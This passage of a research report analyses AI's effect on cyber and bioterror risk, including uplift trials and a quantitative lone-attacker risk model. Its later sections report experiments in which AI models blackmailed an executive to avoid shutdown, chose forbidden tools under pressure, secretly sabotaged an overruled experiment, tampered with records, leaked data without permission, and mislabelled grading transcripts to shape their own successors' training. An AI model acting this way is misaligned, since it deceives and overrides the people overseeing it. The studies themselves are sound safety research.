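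The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) makes the fall in its median look less dramatic:

| First known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years later | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years later | 26% | 19% |

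The share within the first month hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were very old and more were a few months old. A large increase in new CVEs could cause this even if attackers worked no faster, because a larger share of the available flaws would be recent. Still, the increase from 9% to 15% in the second row is what one would expect if attackers were turning disclosures into exploits faster, so it is worth watching.

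Rapid7's figures are hard to compare with these because they cover only severe new flaws and include no total from which to calculate a rate. The date CISA lists a flaw also depends partly on how fast CISA works. VulnCheck found that timing in 2025 was much the same as in 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon's data come from incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. They therefore can't show the effect of models released in 2026. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days from disclosure to evidence of exploitation after removing zero-days and bulk catalogue listings, which shows how much the method matters.

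The clearest change so far is in the amount of exploit code. Condon told Cybersecurity Dive that defenders had long treated public exploit code as an important sign of risk. It is now a weaker sign that a capable person is interested in the flaw, because anyone can ask a model to write some.

This calm may not last. Project Glasswing gave the best model to defenders first. Mosk cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading free-to-download Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. If Mythos Preview's lead lasted about as long, attackers would have first had a similar model sometime between about August and November 2026. VulnCheck's data end in June, before that range, and Mosk's end in October, within it.

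If the fixed cost of writing exploits holds attackers back, as in Allodi and Massacci's model, cheap AI-made exploits should lead them to use more flaws, and sooner. If the main limit is making money from the victims, as Florêncio and Herley's account suggests, cheaper exploits will change much less. Mosk's results fit the second explanation better for now, because exploit code increased and known exploitation didn't. But an AI system that also chose the victims, broke in and stole the data would lower the other costs of an attack too.

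### What carries over to mass-casualty attacks

Attackers use about 1% of disclosed software flaws because they already have enough flaws that work. They are numerous, often paid, and busy every day, so the unused flaws are not evidence that they are harmless or restrained.

The 1% figure should not be applied to biological weapons, because it is a rate per flaw and a threat model for terrorism needs a rate per person or group. A comparable figure from computer crime would be the share of people able to exploit flaws who attack someone, which none of these studies measures. Even that figure would probably be a poor guide, because mass murder, unlike theft, is usually unprofitable.

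Computer attacks are also easier to repeat than biological ones. A criminal whose exploit fails against one company can learn from the failure and try the next company within minutes. Someone attempting a biological attack may get one chance, after months of work and at serious risk of arrest or infection, which should make any given attempt less likely to succeed. A change in the risk of biological attack would also be much harder to detect. Hundreds of flaws become known exploited vulnerabilities every six months, so a large effect of AI on computer crime should show up within a year or two. Biological attacks are so rare that the risk could triple without leaving any trace in the record for decades.

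The finding that attackers choose methods by weighing expense and effort against reward carries over better. It matches the evidence that terrorists usually prefer guns and bombs, and it suggests that giving attackers another possible method will often change nothing. But criminals already had more working exploits than they could use when AI began to supply extra ones. People who want to kill with germs have hardly ever had a working method, so a first one could matter far more to them than another exploit does to a ransomware gang.

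## Trials of AI help to novices and the risk estimates built on them

Researchers use uplift trials to test whether an AI model would give beginners a working method. Some beginners attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. The researchers supply the intent by recruiting volunteers who agree to attempt the task. They also supply most of the opportunity, since the volunteers don't have to hide from the police. The trial can therefore measure how likely people are to succeed if they try, but not how many would try.

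Some researchers have combined the two questions. In the most detailed attempt, the estimated chance that a lone attacker will start an epidemic is 0.15% a year, rising to about 1.0% if AI models become good at coaching people through laboratory work. Nearly half of that rise depends on an assumption about intent.

### A trial of written plans

In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4. Plans from the group with the model averaged 63%, compared with 25% for the internet-only group, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. But every plan contained critical failures.

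The 2.53 is a ratio of scores, and the ratio of the chances of success could be very different. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps and fails if any is wrong. A plan with six correct steps is much better than one with two, but both fail. Going from nine correct steps to ten would add little to the score but turn a failure into a success. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model helped people write better plans, but weak evidence about whether anyone could carry one out.

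A trial's design can also shrink or enlarge the uplift it finds. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer, with or without AI models. For one long virology problem, the researchers gave the novices the published paper the task was based on. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the possible uplift, because a model could otherwise have helped people find the paper.

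### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

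The volunteers' tasks resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how to do any of this. They got a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

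Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. A difference of one person is no reason to think that AI made people worse at the tasks, but it is also weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

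The more detailed results suggest a modest benefit. On the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Across the later tasks, more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered main comparison.

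### Why the models helped so little

One possible reason is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that state weapons programmes also struggled to pass on. Volunteers in both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation, since a video can show how to hold a pipette. But over half of the internet-only group managed the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be hard because of the tacit knowledge involved.

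The other possibility is that the models gave bad advice. The volunteers struggled with the DNA task, which required choosing the right fragments and supplies, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often got these wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the volunteers' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), written for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They also found frequent bad advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

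This matters for newer models because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can replace practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. A beginner might still fail to follow it, so we can't infer from their finding what a new trial would show. But it does make the 2025 result poor grounds for confidence about the models people use now.

Other SecureBio scientists doubt more generally that attackers' inexperience protects anyone. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals shouldn't rely on attackers lacking them. This is hard to reconcile with the trial's main result, that about 94% of the volunteers failed to complete the core tasks. However, the trial lasted only eight weeks, and even a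 94% failure rate would offer little protection if many people tried.

The trial's volunteers also differed from attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. An attacker whose cells keep dying might give up after two weeks, or might be obsessive enough to continue for a year. The trial allowed at most 156 hours of work. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, and volunteers didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

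### A model of the risk from lone attackers

Even a perfect trial would leave open how much more likely an attack becomes when more people are able to carry one out. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to answer this for one threat, in which an individual or a group of up to five people builds a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. (Righetti is also one of the two senior authors of the laboratory trial.) His model multiplies six quantities:

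expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could build the virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- O is the share of those people who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a trial, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
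- E is the chance that a release causes an epidemic.
- D is the average number of deaths if it does.

The first three quantities give the number of people who could do it, and R covers both wanting to and making the attempt. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. Where AI changes a value, the table shows the value today and then the value with AI:

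| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could build the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| O: would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Righetti labels the third row of his table as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", which appears to be a mistake because elsewhere he calls almost the same numbers a success rate. He says he gave biology PhDs a higher rate because they can more easily offer an innocent explanation for their work. His detailed tables use 26% for the other two groups, but his summary uses 33%.

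The values with AI are for a future system that passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it would have to raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can build an influenza virus within three months. It would also have to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security experts scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

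The 2025 laboratory trial found no sign of a ten-point rise. Its published counts give a standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups that runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet-only group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. This is some evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of the first test, although the tasks were different and the volunteers had less time.

Righetti sets E at about 20%. This combines a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These numbers multiply to 16% and rest heavily on private conversations with experts. For D, he uses 2.5 million deaths, based on the record of natural epidemics. Such averages depend strongly on very rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Most of the estimates he compares lie between 1 million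 and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out these rare epidemics lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### How long attackers would keep trying

Righetti's estimates of laboratory success depend on perseverance, because a beginner who works for a year has a much better chance than one who stops after a month. He assumes that about half of the remaining attackers drop out each time the period doubles. If S(t) is the share of one-month attackers who would continue for at least t months, then:

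S(t) = 1/t

About a third would last three months, a sixth would last six months and a twelfth would last a year. Righetti treats this curve as very uncertain, and estimates that between 35% and 70% would continue through each doubling of time.

Some of Righetti's evidence comes from Rose Hadshar, who judged how long the plotters had worked on 13 CBRN plots and on 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives. At least 46% of the CBRN plots lasted three months or more, and at least 23% lasted a year or more. Righetti also used a survey of forecasters and, as a rough check, figures on how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

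The sample of plots is biased in two opposite directions. Many plots ended because police arrested the plotters, who might otherwise have continued for years. But people who lost interest after a few weeks would rarely have been noticed, so the databases probably contain too many persistent plotters.

Righetti illustrates why perseverance matters for AI with a hypothetical group of ten would-be attackers, of whom eight would give up after one month and two would last three months. If one month's work gives a 10% chance of success and three months' work gives 50%, an average of 1.8 attackers succeed. If AI compresses three months of progress into one, all ten have a 50% chance and an average of five succeed, even though nobody has become more determined.

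The forecasters' answers suggest that this effect could be large. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of building the virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. After allowing for people who drop out, Righetti calculates that about 85% of the successes would come from people who work for at least six months. An AI model would therefore have to speed beginners up greatly in their first few months to make a big difference. In the laboratory trial, the clearest gain in speed was six days.

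### How often people would try

The attempt rate, R, is the hardest part of the model to estimate. Righetti counts someone as making an attempt if they spend at least a month in a given year seriously trying to build a virus for an epidemic attack. He approaches the rate in four ways:

| Approach | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Past attempts to get CBRN weapons | About 0.01 |
| Other rare kinds of violence | About 0.1 |
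| Extreme beliefs, and how often believers act | More than 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, for science graduates | Less than 0.01 to 100 |

For the first approach, he started with a database of 48 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued biological agents. Only 13 of these involved something other than a toxin. Hadshar also went through past groups and asked which would have wanted an epidemic weapon if the technology had existed. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones.

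For the second, Righetti compared epidemic terrorism with mass shootings, serial killings, deliberate crashes by airline pilots, and plots to assassinate American presidents. He thinks epidemic terrorism is probably much rarer than most of these, but uses the presidential plots as a rough guide.

The third approach starts from beliefs that someone might use to justify causing an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or the hope of an apocalypse. Righetti relied partly on the sizes of online forums to estimate how many Americans hold these beliefs, then looked at how often people with other extreme views turn to violence. This approach leaves out attackers without an ideology, so he treats the result as a minimum. He gives the survey little weight because some answers were absurdly high, such as 1 in 1,000.

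The model then uses 0.03 attempts per million for science graduates and ten times that rate for biology PhDs. Righetti thinks experts are more likely to think of making an attempt and to expect it to succeed, and he mentions Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters.

But the 0.1 in the second row of the table seems to be wrong. Righetti's appendix counts 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War. With about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years, that is one plot per 400 million adults a year, as the appendix says. The main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million, which is about 30 times too high.

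The appendix's overall estimate is also much lower than the model's. It puts a given person's chance of making a serious attempt in a year at 1 in 1 billion, with a 90% range from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million. The model's figure of 0.03 per million, or about 1 in 33 million, is 30 times the appendix's best guess and above its range.

There is a case for adjusting attempt rates upwards, because many plots never become public. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people in the United States who intend to use the poison ricin is more than 30 times the estimate from the public record. But the model multiplies its inputs, so if every attempt rate were 30 times lower, the yearly risk would be about 0.005% today and 0.035% with AI.

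### The rise from 0.15% to 1.0%

With the published attempt rates, Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could build a virus today and 981,000 could with the AI system he describes. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). These estimates assume that nobody adds safeguards, because Righetti wants to show what safeguards would be worth.

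The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. An estimate based only on capability would have overstated the increase in risk.

However, the model also assumes that people become more willing to try. Righetti doubles the attempt rate for everyone except biology PhDs, on the grounds that more people might attempt an attack if they knew that AI had greatly improved their chances. Multiplying the values in his summary table shows how much this matters:

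| Yearly chance | Today | With AI, same attempt rates | With AI, higher attempt rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by a biology PhD | 0.60% | 1.21% | 1.21% |
| Release by a science graduate | 0.20% | 2.18% | 4.36% |
| Release by anyone else | 0.07% | 0.66% | 1.32% |
| All releases | 0.87% | 4.04% | 6.88% |
| Epidemic (20% of releases) | 0.17% | 0.81% | 1.38% |

The totals differ a little from Righetti's because he ran simulations over the whole range of each value. The risk rises by 0.64 percentage points with attempt rates fixed and by 1.20 points with higher attempt rates, so 47% of the modelled increase depends on the assumption that more people would try. Using the 26% from his detailed tables instead of 33% gives about 0.7% and 1.1% in the last row and leaves the 47% share almost the same.

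If the attempt rates doubled but nobody became more capable, the risk would rise by only about 0.05 points, so intent alone does not cause half of the increase. Most of the extra risk comes from the combination of more attempts and greater capability, because a higher attempt rate matters more when more people could succeed. Righetti makes this point and warns that leaving out such interactions could badly underestimate the risk.

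Righetti's reason for raising the rate is plausible. A year's work with a 1% chance of success is unattractive even to someone who wants a catastrophe, and a few months' work with a 20% chance would tempt more people. But no data favor doubling the rate over raising it by 10% or tenfold. He also cites a study suggesting that COVID-19, which showed everyone what an epidemic can do, didn't make biological weapons noticeably more prominent for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. A fair report would give the risk with and without the change in R, because a laboratory trial could support the rest of the increase but not the part that comes from R.

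Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to give their own values. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is close to his result, but they had read a draft of his reasoning first, which may have moved their answers closer to his. They disagreed with each other so much that for some quantities their 90% ranges didn't overlap.

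### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

The second figure depends on a test score, so it assumes that a model with a high score would greatly help people in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because of their scores on a test of that kind, the Virology Capabilities Test, but the volunteers who used them were no more likely than the others to complete all three core tasks.

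Most forecasters hadn't expected this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a second survey by the Institute, which asked 77 people to predict the trial's result before it came out:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
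| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the most about the work, perhaps because experts forget how hard their own skills were to learn. The survey included only 17 virologists, so this result could partly be chance.

The same forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. Among the 15 whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

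These changes are small for such a large surprise, but that may be reasonable because the trial covered only one part of the route to an outbreak and the forecasters expected models to improve. Their estimates also included accidents, such as laboratory leaks, and an AI model that helps novices has little effect on how often professionals have accidents.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it. Their median estimate was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% before, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk of an outbreak. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold increase in the number of capable people raises the risk sevenfold. The model covers only deliberate attacks by lone actors and very small groups, which probably explains much of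 the difference.

The forecasters didn't expect such a large uplift soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. Most of the forecasters had predicted the first trial badly, so these numbers deserve limited trust, and this time the error could be in the other direction.

### What the historical record can test

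As far as anyone knows, no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic. This is strong evidence against very high estimates of the risk. If the risk had been 20% a year for the past 25 years, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would be about 0.4%. But 25 years is too short a period to distinguish between the numbers in Righetti's model, because the chance of seeing none would be 96% at a risk of 0.15% a year and 78% at 1.0%. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without such an epidemic to make 1.0% implausible, and AI models will change much sooner than that.

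The estimates of risk with AI are even harder to check, because they describe a world that didn't exist during those years. Analysts therefore can't use the historical record, which contains no such attacks, to reject the estimates or to support them.

The record of attempts is more useful, because attempts should be much more common than epidemics. If Righetti's attempt rates held for everyone in his three groups, about 2.6 people a year, or more than 80 between 1993 and 2024, would have spent at least a month trying to build a virus for an epidemic attack. For that period, the database he used has 13 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents other than toxins. Hardly any terrorists have sought a pathogen that could cause an epidemic.

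The gap could mean the rates are too high. But the model applies them only to people who could succeed, and those people may be more willing to try than the rest of their group. Most failed attempts could also go unrecorded, since a man who spends six weeks trying to keep cells alive in his garage and then gives up is unlikely to appear in any database. More laboratory trials won't settle which explanation is right. Righetti thinks government agencies may be able to narrow the uncertainty about attempts, because they have records that outside researchers can't see.

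## Tests of what AI models tend to do

When the dangerous actor is an AI system, researchers can test its propensities instead of guessing attempt rates from sparse records. Such tests are also relevant to an old argument in AI safety that sufficiently capable systems will tend to seek power whatever their goals. If the argument is right, high capability is good evidence of future dangerous behaviour.

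### Why capability might bring dangerous aims with it

An AI system with the goal of curing a disease would benefit from more money and computers, and it couldn't cure anything if someone switched it off. Much the same would be true of a system with the goal of designing bridges. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, whose best-known advocates are Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the idea would let us predict some of what a rational system will pursue even if we knew nothing about its final goals.

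Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
3. They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but an argument that AI will cause catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To establish the third claim, someone has to show that AI systems will care so little about people that nothing outweighs the benefits of power.

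Defenders of the argument reply that training often produces goals nobody wanted. In one of Thorstad's examples, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. A more capable system might also hide a bad goal.

Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but notes that many involve very simple systems and that none comes close to a catastrophe. He thinks language models understand human instructions too well to make mistakes this crude. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model that answers correctly in conversation may still act differently when it has a task to finish.

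### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the normal case. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns agents that choose the best possible actions for their goals. A simple example gives the main idea. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and pick its favourite of k other outcomes. If we assign the value of every outcome at random from the same distribution, each of the k + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Therefore:

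P(staying on is best) = k / (k + 1)

If an AI can either shut down or stay on and reach one of nine other outcomes, staying on is the better choice for 90% of random goals. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that keeping options open is better for most possible goals.

The proof is sound, but developers don't pick goals at random. If training reliably gives a system a strong preference for shutting down on request, it doesn't matter how many other goals it could have had. Staying on also falls far short of taking over the world. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't establish the third claim.

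In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that rational agents lean towards preserving their current desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices for later, even when their desires are chosen at random. He doesn't find a general lean towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He thinks the result supports Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly.

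Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have replied to the complaint about random goals. Many goals can fit the same training record, so a system that behaved well in training could still have any of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that such a system is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but warns that it may predict little, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power until we know its goals. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-total power.

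Instrumental convergence is a reason to test for power-seeking, especially in very capable systems. We need experiments to find out how often a particular model will seek power, because we can't infer that from instrumental convergence.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's June 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the most famous scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

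In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical account of that work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the behaviour arose and how to remove it. They think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered tool use. Outside familiar situations, the models reverted to patterns from their original training text, which included plenty of science fiction about rebellious machines. Harmful behaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

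They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of harmful behaviour in three scenarios, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
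| Conversations advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

After this training, the model's propensity to blackmail fell by about 95%. None of the training was meant to make it worse at writing a threatening email, so that ability presumably stayed much the same. A model's ability to blackmail someone is therefore poor evidence that it will.

A low rate of misbehaviour in one test may not carry over to others. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling a test lowered misbehaviour in that test but not in a separate set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some of this training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

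### The chimpanzee comparison

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of this research repeats a mistake made in the 1960s and 1970s, when scientists tried to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which convinced many people that apes could use language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs demanding an orange, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

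Summerfield and colleagues have similar complaints about studies of "scheming", which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want. One is that famous anecdotes leave out important details. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had tricked a worker hired online into solving a test meant to block bots. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website, and had done the browsing because the model couldn't.

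Summerfield and colleagues also object to scenarios that push models towards bad behaviour. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal, so they consider the result weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. They compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which is no sign that the actor is violent in real life. For the same reason, they dislike descriptions of models as "willing" to do harm or "pretending" to obey.

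Many of the studies also lack a control. When a model is told both to finish its maths problems and to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If its answers are just as inconsistent, the shutdown result may only reflect confusion about conflicting instructions.

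These are good criticisms of the 96% figure as a measure of danger. But the scenario can't have forced the result, because later models didn't resort to blackmail. An experiment with a leading set-up can still show that a behaviour is possible and that one model is more prone to it than another.

Summerfield and colleagues also respond to the objection that propensity doesn't matter because a model capable of scheming is already a serious risk. They agree that capability alone creates some risk, but consider it a risk "of a different order" because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI system will act on its own, but a bad one to the worry about misuse, because a fully compliant model would also follow a terrorist's instructions.

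### Tests with pressure and controls

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test that deals with some of these problems. It has 979 scenarios, each tested under six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and "self-proliferation", in which an AI system copies or modifies itself without human oversight. The model gets a safe tool and a harmful one, is told that both will finish the job, and is explicitly warned not to use the harmful one. All the tools are simulated, so a model needs no dangerous skill to choose the harmful one.

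The safe tool then keeps returning errors, and the pressure increases. Depending on the task, the model may be short of time, money or other resources, or it may receive messages about its own survival, a chance to gain power, or whether anyone is evaluating it. Every model that Sehwag and colleagues highlight chose the harmful tool more often under high pressure than under none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest.

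Tool names also had a large effect. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tools had innocent-sounding names, though their functions and the warnings stayed the same. A model that had understood the warnings should have refused either way. o4-mini seems to have relied partly on alarming words, which is a weak safeguard.

Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general ability was largely unrelated to its propensity score. This is some evidence against the view that harmful tendencies grow with capability. It doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because developers put different amounts of effort into safety training, and the argument is mainly about much more capable systems.

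The 79.0% score measures how often a model broke the rules after repeated failures. The safe tool never worked, so the model could finish the task only by breaking the rules, and most real tasks go more smoothly. The score is better evidence that models take reckless shortcuts than that they desire power.

### Models from 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, returned to the subject with newer models from six developers. In one scenario, a model works as a research assistant at an AI company, where its colleagues have overruled its objections to an experiment on another AI system. In another, the founder of a failing company asks for help that would hide a suspicious payment from investors. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each model secretly interfered with the experiment, openly interfered without permission, or tampered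 with the company's records:

| Model | Secret interference | Open interference | Tampering with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
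| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro committed secret sabotage far more often than any other model, but it also refused to falsify records more often than most. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment and nearly always helped with the cover-up. A single safety score would hide these differences, because a model that rarely defies its user may be more useful to a dishonest user.

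Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios by testing them on a few models, so another model's low rate may mean only that they hadn't found the scenarios in which it fails. Twenty runs is also a small sample. Gemini secretly intervened in 11 of them, and the 95% interval for that rate is 34% to 74%.

One experiment has the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Claude models graded transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed only what the graders read about how the labels would affect later training. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the correct label would discourage such refusals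 in future models, and 16.7% of the time when the consequences were reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%.

The stated consequence clearly affected the labels. This resembles the lean towards preserving one's desires that Gallow's argument predicts, though the models may simply have applied values Anthropic trained into them. Clearer instructions with a stricter definition of compliance sharply reduced Mythos Preview's error rate, to 6.7%, although the model often declined to give a label. Models from other developers made far fewer of these errors, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

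### Measuring tendency separately from ability

In some runs of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder. In others, it sent his private information to a lawyer and warned the investors without permission. OpenAI's rules call for the model to refuse, which falls between these two responses. A stronger tendency isn't always better or worse, so researchers can't measure tendencies in quite the same way as abilities.

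Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a mathematical way to handle this. Test designers commonly model the chance that someone succeeds at a task as:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a controls how sharply the chance changes, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Extra ability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

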